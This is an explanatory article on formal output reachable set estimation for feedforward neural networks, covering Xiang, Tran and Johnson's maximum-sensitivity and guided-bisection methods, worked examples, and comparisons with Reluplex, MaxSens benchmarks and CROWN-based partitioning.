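# Output reachable set estimation for neural networks: the work of Weiming Xiang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor T. Johnson

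## What does it mean to compute the output set of a neural network?

Output reachable set estimation is a way of checking a trained neural network before anyone relies on it. The user specifies a set of inputs, and the method returns a region guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from them. If that region contains no dangerous outputs, the network is safe for every input in the set, including those never tested. Weiming Xiang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor T. Johnson, then at Vanderbilt University, published two methods of this kind in 2017 and extended them over the next three years.

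Estimating a neural network's output set is a problem in formal verification, the part of computer science that proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Formal verification is mature for ordinary software. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe an analyser, used on flight software in the aviation industry, that checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors. Neural networks had nothing comparable. Training sets their weights from examples, and nobody writes down the rule that the weights follow. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, gave this as the reason such networks remained confined to systems with the lowest safety requirements.

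### The output set and the safety condition

The networks in question are multilayer perceptrons: feedforward networks in which each layer applies weights, adds a bias and passes the result through an activation function. Layer number $\ell$ computes

$$y^{[\ell]} = f_\ell\left(W^{[\ell]} x^{[\ell]} + \theta^{[\ell]}\right)$$

where $x^{[\ell]}$ is the list of numbers entering the layer, $W^{[\ell]}$ the table of weights, $\theta^{[\ell]}$ the list of biases and $f_\ell$ the activation function, which acts on each number separately. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so the whole network amounts to a single function $F$. A common choice of activation function is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Others, such as the logistic function, are smooth S-shaped curves. Without activation functions the network would be one linear map and easy to analyse. With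 them, a small change in the input can switch some neurons on and others off, and the map bends in a great many places.

Take a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed inputs. The output reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network gives for them:

$$\mathcal{Y} = \{F(x) : x \in \mathcal{X}\}$$

This set usually has infinitely many members, so to compute it means to find a finite description, for example a list of boxes or of linear inequalities, that a computer can store and compare with other sets. The comparison that matters is with the safety specification $\mathcal{S}$, the set of acceptable outputs. Everything outside $\mathcal{S}$ is the unsafe region, $\neg\mathcal{S}$, and the network is safe on $\mathcal{X}$ exactly when the reachable set does not meet it:

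$$\mathcal{Y} \cap \neg\mathcal{S} = \emptyset$$

Since $\mathcal{Y}$ is hard to compute, the first method by Xiang and colleagues computes an over-approximation, a set $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ that contains all of $\mathcal{Y}$ and possibly more. They call it a reachable set estimation, a slightly misleading name because it involves no statistical guesswork. If $\tilde{\mathcal{Y}}$ does not intersect the unsafe region, then neither does $\mathcal{Y}$, which proves that the network is safe.

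If an overestimate of the reachable set overlaps the unsafe region, the network may be safe or unsafe. For example, a network might have a single input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons that compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and an output equal to their sum. The output is the absolute value of $x$, so the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 1. A method that bounds each neuron separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, and concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2. This interval contains every possible output but is twice as wide as necessary, because the two neurons can never both reach 1 for the same input. If outputs above 2.5 are unsafe, the wide interval is enough to prove safety. If outputs above 1.5 are unsafe, the interval overlaps the unsafe region although the network is safe. If outputs above 0.8 are unsafe, the interval also overlaps the unsafe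 region, but the network is unsafe.

### Why test runs cannot settle the matter

An alternative to computing the output set is to run the network on many inputs and check the outputs. This can prove the network unsafe by finding one unsafe output, but it cannot prove the network safe, because it tests only finitely many points from an infinite input set.

This is more than a philosophical scruple, since three ReLU neurons are enough to build a trap. The function

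$$h(x) = \frac{1}{w}\bigl(\max(0, x-a) - 2\max(0, x-a-w) + \max(0, x-a-2w)\bigr)$$

is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a+2w$, where it rises to a peak of 1 and falls back. Given any finite list of test inputs, choose a gap between two of them and make $w$ small enough for the spike to fit inside. Add the three neurons to a one-input network with one hidden layer that has passed every test, scaled to make the spike as tall as you like. The enlarged network passes every test too, and it has an unsafe output.

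Xiang and colleagues tested a small network that predicts the position of the end of a two-jointed robot arm. They found no unsafe output in 5,000 random runs, but did not conclude from this that the network was safe. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) raised the same problem in *Reluplex* for aircraft collision avoidance. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a continuous network could still behave wrongly between them.

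The network's weights provide information that the test runs don't. A narrow, tall spike in the output requires very large weights, so the weights can be used to calculate a limit on how far the output may move between two tested points. The first of the Vanderbilt methods uses such a limit, which Xiang, Tran and Johnson named maximum sensitivity. It is the largest change in output that an input change of bounded size can cause around a given input.

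### Sound and complete

A verification method is sound if its verdicts of "safe" and "unsafe" are never wrong. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time and memory. The maximum-sensitivity method has three possible answers: "safe" when the over-approximation avoids the unsafe region, "unsafe" when a simulation (one evaluation of the network at one input) lands in it, and "uncertain" otherwise. Xiang and colleagues claim that the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts are sound, but the method is not complete because it can answer "uncertain". In a second paper, *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) set out to compute $\mathcal{Y}$ itself. With an exact set, any overlap with the unsafe region contains a real output of the network, so the answer is always "safe" or "unsafe".

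The literature does not use "soundness" and "completeness" uniformly. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses a weaker definition of soundness, which requires only that a property hold whenever a method reports that it does. Under this definition, a method that reports a violation whenever an over-approximation touches the unsafe region is still sound, even if some of those reports are false alarms. The false alarms make the method incomplete.

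The software also doesn't match the definitions exactly, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers and computers round. Katz and colleagues ran their solver in rounded arithmetic for speed, measured the accumulated error at intervals and corrected it when it passed one millionth. They acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. Urban and Miné find that even complete methods typically offer no guarantee about rounding.

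### What existed in 2017

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented what Urban and Miné describe as the first formal verification method for neural networks. The method replaces each smooth activation function with a coarser, piecewise description that encloses its curve. This produces an abstract network, and if the abstract network is safe, the real one is too. The abstract network is then checked by a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic constraints. If the solver finds an unsafe output, the input behind it may be a true counterexample or a product of the coarse description. In the second case, the method refines the description and tries again.

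The networks were tiny. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) describes the test case as a robot arm with six degrees of freedom, a network with three hidden neurons, and 141 training examples. Urban and Miné report that a tenfold gain in precision made the solver's problem a hundred times larger, and that in a follow-up comparison, SMT solvers handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons.

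decomposition.al also raised a blunter objection. Why prove that outputs stay within a range, when a line of code can clip them to it? For a fixed range this is fair, and it applies to the Vanderbilt robot arm as much as to Pulina and Tacchella's, though clipping a wild prediction of the arm's position would only turn it into a plausible wrong one. The objection loses its force when the acceptable outputs depend on the inputs. An aircraft system may quite properly report "clear of conflict", but not when another aircraft is close and on a collision course, and no clipping of the output can enforce that.

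In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, with aircraft as the test case. Each ReLU neuron is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, returning zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear and linear programming can handle it. The naive approach tries every pattern of states, up to $2^n$ for a network with $n$ ReLU neurons. Reluplex instead extends the simplex algorithm, the standard procedure for linear programs. It temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU function, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs have failed.

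The test set was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons. On eight simple queries with a limit of four hours, Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver answered three. Harder properties took far longer. Katz and colleagues proved one, about a distant and much slower intruder, for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours of total computing time, but ran out of time on the other four. A complete method may therefore still fail to return an answer in practice. Reluplex was still a large step up from 20 neurons, and researchers continue to build on it. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

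There is a reason to expect such running times. Katz and colleagues argued that the basic question, whether some allowed input leads to an output in a given region, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their construction turns a classic logic problem, 3-SAT, into a network. The problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its three parts to be true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A neuron computing

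$$1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

gives 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all $n$ clauses, and the total can reach $n$ only if some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast general method for checking outputs would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, and with it for every problem in the class NP.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired two flaws in the original proof. The proof did not bound the size of the numbers that a witness might need, and its method for forcing continuous inputs to behave like true and false did not quite work. With these repairs, the conclusion holds in a stronger form, since the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem becomes tractable when the number of ReLU neurons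 is bounded, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the neurons that switch. Unless P equals NP, every method will therefore either take impractically long or leave questions unanswered on some networks.

### From switched systems to neural networks

Xiang, Tran and Johnson came to the problem from control theory, where engineers had long asked which states a physical system can reach. Their earlier work dealt with switched linear systems, which switch between several linear laws of motion, roughly as a car changes gear. *Reachable set estimation and control for switched linear systems with dwell-time restriction* (December 2016) gave conditions that keep such a system inside a prescribed set, provided that it follows each law for a minimum time before switching. *Output Reachable Set Estimation for Switched Linear Systems* (October 2017) enclosed the system's outputs in a union of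 ellipsoids. Both papers use Lyapunov functions, which are quantities similar to energy that stay within a known bound as the system moves, so the state never leaves the region defined by that bound.

Researchers studying neural networks kept the vocabulary and the method of enclosing an intractable set in a manageable one, but they needed a different main tool from Lyapunov functions. Those functions suit systems that evolve in time, including recurrent networks modelled by differential equations, but a multilayer perceptron only maps an input to an output. Xiang and colleagues say that they introduced maximum sensitivity for this reason. They took the rest of the idea from simulation-based verification, in which engineers run a system from a few starting points and prove how far neighbouring runs can diverge from them.

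Their papers on networks present two methods. The first bounds the outputs of any network whose activation functions are monotonic, meaning they never decrease as their input grows. The second computes exact output sets, but only for ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues list the first as MaxSens, an incomplete method, and the second as ExactReach, a complete one.

- 2017: Xiang and colleagues release the maximum-sensitivity method for general activation functions.
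- 25 December 2017: Xiang and colleagues release the exact method for ReLU networks, which describes outputs by unions of polyhedra (sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities).
- November 2018: the maximum-sensitivity paper appears in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, as Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018), *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multilayer Neural Networks*.
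- 2018 to 2020: the general strand gains guided bisection, which divides the input set only where a finer division helps, and moves on to networks that steer physical systems. In the exact strand, star sets take the place of polyhedra.

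## How can a finite number of simulations bound every output?

The maximum-sensitivity method accounts for untested inputs by adding a margin to each simulated output. It divides the input set into small boxes, or cells, runs the network once at the centre of each cell, and calculates from the weights how far any other input in the cell could move the output. The simulated output and its margin define a box of possible outputs. Because the cells cover the whole input set, these output boxes together contain every output the network can produce from that set. Xiang and colleagues call the cells lattices and the output boxes reachtubes.

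### The margin around one simulation

A cell with centre $x_i$ and radius $\delta$ contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the centre's by at most $\delta$. With two inputs it is a square, with three a cube. In symbols, the maximum sensitivity at the centre is

$$\epsilon_F(x_i, \delta) = \max_{\|\Delta x\|_\infty \le \delta} \|F(x_i + \Delta x) - F(x_i)\|_\infty$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ stands for the largest absolute value in a list of numbers.

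Researchers had previously studied the sensitivity of neural networks as an average over many inputs and weights. This average is useful for choosing an architecture or improving a training algorithm, but a safety proof can't rely on it, because a rare deviation can be very large even when the average is small.

The calculation goes through the network one layer at a time. Consider a neuron with weights $w_j$ and bias $\theta$, whose weighted sum at the centre is $b = \sum_j w_j x_j + \theta$. Two optimisation problems ask for the largest and smallest values of this sum when each $x_j$ may move by up to $\delta$. Both are linear and have an obvious solution. To get the largest sum, move each input up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative; for the smallest, do the opposite. This gives

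$$\beta_{\max} = b + \delta \sum_j |w_j|, \qquad \beta_{\min} = b - \delta \sum_j |w_j|$$

The two problems contain no integer variables, and Xiang and colleagues point out that a programmer can write down the solutions in advance. However, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this step as a mixed-integer linear program, which would be much harder to solve.

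The activation function $f$ comes next. Because it never decreases, its extreme values over the interval from $\beta_{\min}$ to $\beta_{\max}$ lie at the two ends, and the neuron's output can deviate from its central value by at most

$$\gamma = \max\bigl(|f(\beta_{\max}) - f(b)|,\ |f(\beta_{\min}) - f(b)|\bigr)$$

The largest $\gamma$ in the layer is the layer's maximum sensitivity. It becomes the radius $\delta$ for the next layer, and the procedure repeats until the last layer gives the margin for the whole network.

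The method requires only that the activation function be monotonic, as ReLU, the logistic function and tanh are. GELU, which many language models use, isn't monotonic. It dips below zero before it rises, so checking only the two ends of an interval could miss its lowest point.

### One cell worked through

Xiang and colleagues' first example is a network with two inputs, five hidden tanh neurons and two linear outputs, with randomly generated weights. Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and they divide this input square into 25 cells of radius 0.1. The middle cell is centred at (0.5, 0.5).

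The first hidden neuron has weights −0.9507 and −0.7680 and bias 1.1836, so its weighted sum at the centre is 0.324. Within the cell the sum can move by 0.1 × (0.9507 + 0.7680), or 0.172, in either direction. The tanh of the sum is 0.313 at the centre, 0.459 at the top of the range and 0.151 at the bottom. The larger of the two deviations is the downward one, 0.162. The same arithmetic for all five neurons gives:

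| Hidden neuron | Sum at centre | Range of the sum | Largest deviation of tanh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.324 | 0.152 to 0.496 | 0.162 |
| 2 | −0.410 | −0.510 to −0.310 | 0.088 |
| 3 | −0.721 | −0.796 to −0.646 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 0.504 to 0.624 | 0.046 |
| 5 | −0.704 | −0.857 to −0.550 | 0.106 |

The output layer therefore receives a radius of 0.1621 for all five neurons, even though neuron 4 can move by only 0.046. The absolute weights sum to 4.3438 for the first output and 4.4625 for the second. Multiplying the larger sum by the radius gives a margin of about 0.72 for both outputs. The network's output at the centre is (−3.14, 0.64), so the output box runs from −3.86 to −2.41 in the first coordinate and from −0.09 to 1.36 in the second.

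This box is much larger than necessary. At the corners of the cell, neither output deviates by more than about 0.25, roughly a third of the calculated margin. About half of the excess comes from giving every hidden neuron the largest radius of any, and keeping a separate bound for each neuron would reduce the margin to 0.49. The other half arises because the hidden neurons share their inputs, as in the earlier absolute-value network, so they cannot all push an output as far as possible at once. For example, the second output falls furthest if neuron 1 goes down and neuron 5 goes up, but neuron 1 reaches its lowest value only when the second input rises, and neuron 5 reaches its highest only when that input falls.

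The example contradicts the paper's claim that the chained calculation computes maximum sensitivity, which Xiang and colleagues define as the smallest valid bound. The claim is correct for a single layer, but for two or more layers the calculation gives only an upper bound on maximum sensitivity. The safety guarantee still holds, because it requires only that the margin never be too small. If a layer's inputs deviate by no more than the given radius, its outputs deviate by no more than the calculated radius, and this is true at every layer in turn.

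### From output boxes to a verdict

The verification algorithm checks the simulations for an unsafe output before it computes any output boxes. It returns UNSAFE only if an unsafe output comes from a cell whose centre is in the input set, because cells at the edge may extend outside the set. If it finds no such output, it uses the boxes to decide between SAFE and UNCERTAIN.

Xiang and colleagues' second example uses the same network, with the first input between −1 and 2 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. The network is safe if its first output stays between −3.7 and −1.5. With a radius of 0.1, there are 15 cells and the verdict is UNCERTAIN. The cell worked through above is one of the 15, and its box alone is enough to prevent a SAFE verdict. The box reaches down to −3.86, below the limit of −3.7, although the first output at the cell's corners never falls below −3.29. With a radius of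 0.05, four smaller cells replace it, and their boxes reach no lower than about −3.57. There are now 60 cells in total, and the verdict is SAFE.

If the activation functions are continuous, sufficiently small cells nearly always give a definite answer. The margins shrink towards zero as the cells do, so if every output is some distance from the unsafe region, small enough cells will lead to SAFE. If some input gives an output inside the unsafe region, then so do the inputs close to it, and with small enough cells one of the centres will be among them. The exception is a network whose outputs touch the edge of the unsafe region without entering it, for which the result can remain UNCERTAIN at every radius. In practice, then, the main obstacle to a definite answer is the amount of computation that small cells require. The algorithm doesn't refine the cells itself, so a user who gets UNCERTAIN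 has to choose a smaller radius and start again.

### Results on small networks

On the first example, Xiang and colleagues tried four radii:

| Radius | Simulations | Computation time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s |

The output boxes fitted more tightly at each step. Running time grew much more slowly than the number of simulations, presumably because fixed overheads account for most of the time in such short runs. As a check, Xiang and colleagues generated 10,000 random outputs, and the estimate at radius 0.1 contained all of them. This is some evidence that the software works, but a very loose estimate would also have passed.

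The robot arm example is more interesting because it includes inputs outside the network's training range. The network has the same shape as before and predicts the position $(x, y)$ of the arm's end from its two joint angles. Xiang and colleagues trained it on angles between 75 and 105 degrees, the arm's normal working zone. They then asked whether its predictions stay within $-14 \le x \le 3$ and $1 \le y \le 17$ for all angles between 60 and 120 degrees, since the arm may occasionally move outside its normal zone. Three quarters of this larger region lies outside the training range.

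The verdict was UNCERTAIN with a radius of 0.05 radians, which requires 121 cells to cover the region, and SAFE with a radius of 0.02, which requires 729. So 729 simulations with margins proved that the predicted positions stay inside a large rectangle, which 5,000 random simulations without margins could not prove. This guarantee is fairly modest, because the positions may still be wrong within the rectangle.

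### The cost of depth

All the networks in these tests have one hidden layer. Margins grow quickly in deeper networks because each layer can multiply the radius it receives. ReLU and tanh never have a slope greater than 1, so the multiplier is at most the layer's largest sum of absolute weights. In the worked example, these sums are 1.7187 for the hidden layer and 4.4625 for the output layer. Their product is 7.67, so a cell of radius 0.1 can have a margin of at most 0.77. The calculated margin is 0.72.

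Suppose a network has seven layers of weights, each of which multiplies the radius by 5. Together they multiply it by $5^7$, or 78,125, so a cell of radius 0.01 ends up with a margin of about 781. The real outputs may hardly move, because positive and negative effects cancel from layer to layer, but the calculation discards the information needed to account for this. Inactive ReLU neurons and the flat ends of tanh slow the growth but don't remove its cause.

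*Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (2018), a follow-up from the same group, states in its conclusion that the error accumulates at each layer. Without much finer cells, which require a lot of computation, the estimates for deep networks become too conservative to be useful.

### The cost of extra inputs

Finer cells are affordable only when the network has few inputs. A box with sides of length 1 and $n$ inputs needs

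$$\left\lceil \frac{1}{2\delta} \right\rceil^n$$

cells of radius $\delta$. (Xiang and colleagues give this formula for a box that, as they define it, has sides of length 2, which would need about $2^n$ times as many.) With two inputs and a radius of 0.01, the count is 2,500. With five inputs, as in the ACAS Xu networks, it is $50^5$, or 312.5 million.

Even 312.5 million cells are feasible for a tiny network. The finest run in the first example took about 0.16 milliseconds per cell, and at that rate they would take some 14 hours. But if the result is UNCERTAIN and the user halves the radius, there are 32 times as many cells, and the next attempt takes 18 days. The method is infeasible for image classifiers. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and dividing the range of each pixel just once gives $2^{784}$ cells, a number with 237 digits.

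Each cell produces exactly one box at every layer, so the number of boxes does not grow with depth, whereas methods that compute exact sets for ReLU networks may have to split their sets repeatedly. The cells are also independent, so many processors can share the work. Liu and colleagues judge that the running time scales well with the number of layers but poorly with the number of inputs. This holds for a fixed set of cells, but a deep network usually needs more cells to give a useful answer.

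### MaxSens in later comparisons

Liu and colleagues' survey calls the method MaxSens and describes its technique as interval arithmetic, which calculates with lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers. The survey lists three ways to draw the box around a layer's outputs. The original method centres the box on the simulated output and gives it the same radius in every direction. A tighter version keeps the centre but gives each neuron its own radius. The tightest version drops the centre too and uses each neuron's lowest and highest values as the bounds, which is ordinary interval arithmetic.

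A single shared radius saves memory because the program stores only one number per layer. Liu and colleagues' software stores full boxes anyway, so they found little benefit in this and implemented the two tighter versions. Their measurements therefore make the 2017 method look slightly better than it is. They also wrote their code for readability rather than speed, so the running times are only a rough guide.

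On a toy network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, MaxSens correctly reported in 1.98 seconds that the property held. Most of the other methods took less than 0.003 seconds. The second test used an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The property requires the network to report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. MaxSens returned "violated" after 0.44 seconds, although the property holds. The survey's definition of soundness allows such false alarms, and the result corresponds to UNCERTAIN in the original paper. Liu and colleagues had made the task easier by fixing three of the five inputs, which left only a two-dimensional region to divide, so the wrong answer has more to do with the network's depth than with its number of inputs.

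Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, ran the survey's code on all 45 ACAS Xu networks with every input free to vary. They tested the property about a distant and much slower intruder, which Katz and colleagues had proved for 41 of the networks. MaxSens finished on every network and reported a violation each time. Their new exact method proved the property for 43 of the networks and ran out of time on the other two, so at least 43 of MaxSens's 45 answers were false alarms. Under this property, two of the inputs are angles that range over a full circle, which is a very large region for a uniform grid.

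A much finer grid might still give a correct answer in both experiments. But a uniform grid divides cells far from the unsafe region as finely as those close to it. In the robot arm test, all 121 cells shrank to the smaller radius, including any whose boxes were already inside the safe region. Xiang, Tran and Johnson next divided only the cells that still needed it.

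## How was the work reduced and extended to control systems?

Between 2018 and 2020, Xiang, Tran and Johnson reduced the computation their method required by giving each neuron its own bounds, which makes each cell's output box smaller, and by dividing cells only when necessary. In the same years, they applied the method to networks that control physical systems, where the calculation must be repeated at every control step.

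### Separate bounds for each neuron

The tighter calculation is ordinary interval arithmetic. It picks the extreme inputs by the signs of the weights, as the 2017 method does, but each input $j$ of a neuron now has its own bounds, $\underline{x}_j$ and $\overline{x}_j$. For a monotonic activation function $f$, the neuron's lowest output is

$$\underline{y} = f\Bigl(\theta + \sum_{w_j \ge 0} w_j \underline{x}_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j \overline{x}_j\Bigr)$$

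and swapping the lower and upper bounds gives the highest output $\overline{y}$. The next layer receives a separate pair of bounds from each neuron, where the 2017 method passed on one radius for the whole layer.

In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Johnson (2018) used these bounds on a uniform grid of cells. They also showed that the activation function doesn't have to be monotonic if its shape is known. For example, the Gaussian function $e^{-z^2}$ peaks at 1 when $z = 0$ and falls on both sides. If the interval for $z$ contains zero, the highest output is 1 and the lowest is the value at the endpoint farther from zero.

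The gain is easy to see on the cell centred at (0.5, 0.5) in the example network from 2017. The five hidden neurons have these output ranges:

| Hidden neuron | Lowest output | Highest output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.151 | 0.459 |
| 2 | −0.470 | −0.301 |
| 3 | −0.662 | −0.569 |
| 4 | 0.465 | 0.554 |
| 5 | −0.695 | −0.501 |

The network's second output has a weight of −1.9154 on neuron 5 and positive weights on the rest. Its lower bound therefore uses the highest output of neuron 5 and the lowest outputs of the others, which gives 0.15. Its upper bound is 1.07, and the first output lies between −3.53 and −2.72. The output box measures 0.81 by 0.92, compared with 1.45 by 1.45 using maximum sensitivity, so its area is a little over a third as large. The smaller box is enough to show that the cell is safe in the second 2017 example, where the first output had to stay above −3.7 and the old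 box reached down to −3.86.

The new box still ignores the inputs that the hidden neurons share, so it remains too large: the outputs at the cell's corners span only about 0.34 by 0.49. The difference between the width of the calculated box and the width of the true output range is called the excess width, where the width of a box means its longest side. Both later papers on bisection prove the same limit on it:

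$$\text{excess width} \le \xi^L \left(\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \|W^{[\ell]}\|\right) \times \text{input width}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\xi$ is a Lipschitz constant (a limit on the slope) that holds for all the activation functions, and $\|W^{[\ell]}\|$ measures the size of a layer's weights and can be taken as the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. For the example cell, $\xi$ is 1 and the limit on the excess is 1.7187 × 4.4625 × 0.2, or 1.53. The actual excess is about 0.44. The limit is loose because the proof bounds the width of the whole output box, which the excess cannot exceed.

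The formula guarantees that halving a cell halves the limit on its error. The papers also conclude that, for a given network, only a narrower input can give a less conservative result. This does not follow, because the theorem does not rule out a better calculation that gives a smaller box for the same cell, and later work found such calculations.

### Dividing cells near the unsafe region

Narrow cells are needed only where a wide cell can't be shown to be safe. In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), Xiang, Tran and Johnson describe a program that starts with the whole input set as a single cell and computes its output box. If the box misses the unsafe region, the cell is safe and the program discards it. Otherwise the program cuts the cell in half and checks each half. It returns SAFE when no cells remain, and UNCERTAIN when a cell narrower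 than a chosen tolerance still has an output box that touches the unsafe region. It never returns UNSAFE, because it runs no simulations that could find an unsafe output. The idea comes from the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, a 1970s technique for bounding a function by repeated bisection.

The first test used a random network with two inputs, five hidden layers of ten neurons and two outputs. Both inputs ranged from −5 to 5, and the result was unsafe if both outputs were at least 1. Guided bisection proved safety with 4,095 cells in 21.45 seconds, while the 2017 method needed 111,556 cells and 294.37 seconds. That is 3.67% of the cells but 7.28% of the time, so each cell took about twice as long. Bisection also evaluates the larger cells that it later splits, and there are nearly as many of these as final cells, which would account for the difference. On the robot arm, guided bisection proved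 safety with 15 cells, compared with 729 in 2017.

Xiang and colleagues also tried a small image classifier with 400 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit. A grid over 400 inputs is infeasible, but they let only nine pixels vary, a three-by-three patch in the top left corner, each by up to 0.5 in either direction. For one image of a 2, they proved after 512 bisections that no such change could alter the network's classification. They then proved the same for all 5,000 images in their set. With a four-by-four patch, they found a change that made the network classify the 2 as a 1. The amount of computation therefore depends on how many inputs vary, not on the total number. The result is narrow, since the corner of a digit image is usually blank and an attacker would have no reason to change only those pixels.

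### Dividing cells at the edge of the output range

Sometimes an engineer wants the network's output range itself, for instance to use in another calculation, and has no fixed unsafe region to guide the bisection. For this case, *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations instead. The program first runs the network on a number of inputs and finds the smallest box around the simulated outputs. It then bisects as before, but stops dividing a cell once the cell's output box lies inside the box around the simulations.

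This is sound even with badly chosen simulations, because they determine only which cells to divide, and every cell keeps an output box that contains all of its outputs. If the simulations miss an extreme output, the box around them is too small, and the program divides more cells than it had to. Leaving a cell whole also loses no precision at the outer limits. Simulated outputs are real outputs, so the box around them lies within the box around the true reachable set, and a cell whose output box stays inside the simulations' box can't push the final limits outwards.

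The estimate may be loose in its interior. If a robot arm must avoid an obstacle in the middle of its range, the output boxes there may be large enough to overlap the obstacle even though the arm never touches it. More simulations, if anything, make this worse, because they let the program leave more cells undivided. Bisection guided by the specification avoids this problem because it divides any cell whose output box touches the unsafe region, wherever that region lies.

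Anyone implementing the method from the papers has to correct some misprints. The 2020 algorithm, printed identically in the preprint and the journal, stops when it removes a cell from its list that is too narrow to divide. It then returns the output boxes of the cells still on the list and those it had already accepted, but omits the removed cell's box, so the estimate could miss some outputs. Adding that box before stopping repairs the guarantee. In the layer formula, Xiang and Johnson's version adds the bias once for every input, and the December 2018 version leaves out the activation function. The 2020 formula is correct.

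Xiang and colleagues compared the guided partition with a uniform one on the robot arm, using 1,000 simulations and a tolerance of 0.01 radians:

| Partition | Cells | Computation time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 16,384 | 4.4254 s |
| Simulation-guided | 397 | 0.1423 s |

The uniform grid is finer than the 729 cells used in 2017 because the aim was now to find a tight range as well as prove safety. Both runs found that $x$ lies between −12.0258 and 1.1173 and $y$ between 2.8432 and 14.8902, so the output stays inside the safe rectangle. Since the ranges agree to four decimal places, both runs evidently used the same interval bounds for each cell, so the saving comes from the partition alone.

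### Better bounds for the same cell

Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, called the simulation-guided method the state of the art in partitioning and improved on it. Their greedy version always divides the cell whose output box extends furthest beyond the simulated outputs. By their account, the original divides the most recently added cell, which may not affect the estimate's outer limits. They also let the user choose the shape of the estimate. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains a set, usually fits better than a box.

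They also replaced interval arithmetic with CROWN, a method that bounds a network's output between two linear functions of its inputs. These functions preserve the link between a deviation and the input that caused it, so opposite effects of the same input can cancel. On the robot arm, with a two-second limit, the greedy partition alone cut the error by 80% compared with the 2020 method, and adding CROWN raised the reduction to 96%.

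In deep networks the bounds matter far more than the choice of cells. Everett and colleagues tested a network with many hidden layers of 100 neurons, allowing each method 100 evaluations. They measured error as the excess area of the estimate relative to the true area:

| Bounds | Partition | Error (convex hull) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | none | 107,000 |
| Interval arithmetic | simulation-guided | 21,000 |
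| Interval arithmetic | greedy | 19,300 |
| CROWN | none | 574 |
| CROWN | simulation-guided | 0.191 |
| CROWN | greedy | 0.165 |

Guided bisection with interval arithmetic was useless here, while the same bisection with CROWN came within 20% of the true area. The greedy rule helped only a little, and it did worse than the original when CROWN was used to find lower bounds on a shallow network. The partitioning method from Vanderbilt has therefore proved more useful than the interval arithmetic originally used with it.

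Tighter bounds can also change what a machine does. In a collision-avoidance simulation by Everett and colleagues, one agent knew the other's position only to within half a metre and chose its moves by their worst-case outcomes. With the tighter bounds, it reached its goal in 7 seconds instead of 9 and still avoided the other agent.

### One period of the control loop

In a neural network control system, the network's output changes the state of a physical system, called the plant, and the new state becomes part of the network's next input. Safety is now a question about a whole stretch of time. The network reads its inputs at fixed moments and holds its output constant until the next reading. Xiang and Johnson published the first version of the closed-loop algorithm in May 2018, and the 2020 paper added guided bisection. Each sampling period has the same steps:

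1. Begin with a set that contains every state the plant could be in.
2. Work out the measurements those states could produce, and combine them with the possible outside commands, such as a driver's chosen speed. This gives the network's input set.
3. Bound the network's outputs over that set. The result is the control set.
4. Pass the state set and the control set to an existing tool for differential equations, which encloses every state the plant could pass through during the period.
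5. Use the enclosure at the end of the period as the state set for the next one.

If no enclosure touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the end of the last period. The algorithm does not guarantee safety after that.

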